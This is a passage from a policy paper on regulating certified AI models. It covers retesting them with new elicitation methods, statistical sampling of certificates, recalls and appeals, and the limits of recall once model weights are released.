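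For narrow models, a new elicitation method would usually affect many certificates at once. The authority could first try the method on positive controls to see whether it reveals more than the old methods did. If it does, the authority could test a random sample of certified models of the same kind. If none of 60 sampled models fails, fewer than about 5% of such certificates are probably wrong, and the remaining models can be retested at renewal. If several fail, the authority should retest all certified models of that kind, starting with the largest and those available to the most people. Retesting is much quicker if the testers have kept their adapters, settings and logs. The US draft requires verifiers to keep their reports and supporting materials for at least five years.

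A developer should be able to contest a recall, but the authority should suspend further training and new releases while it hears the case. The EU's rule that a provider's duties continue while it argues its case is a sensible model. If the new method has revealed a modest ability in one field outside the exemption, restricting access may be enough.

Recall works for a medical device because the manufacturer usually knows where its products went and can repair, replace or remove many of them. A developer can withdraw an AI model only if it has kept the weights private. Expiry has the same limit, since downloaded copies keep working. The authority could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to keep its weights private until the model has passed its first renewal. The model would then be tested with elicitation methods developed over at least one more year before anyone else got a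 copy.
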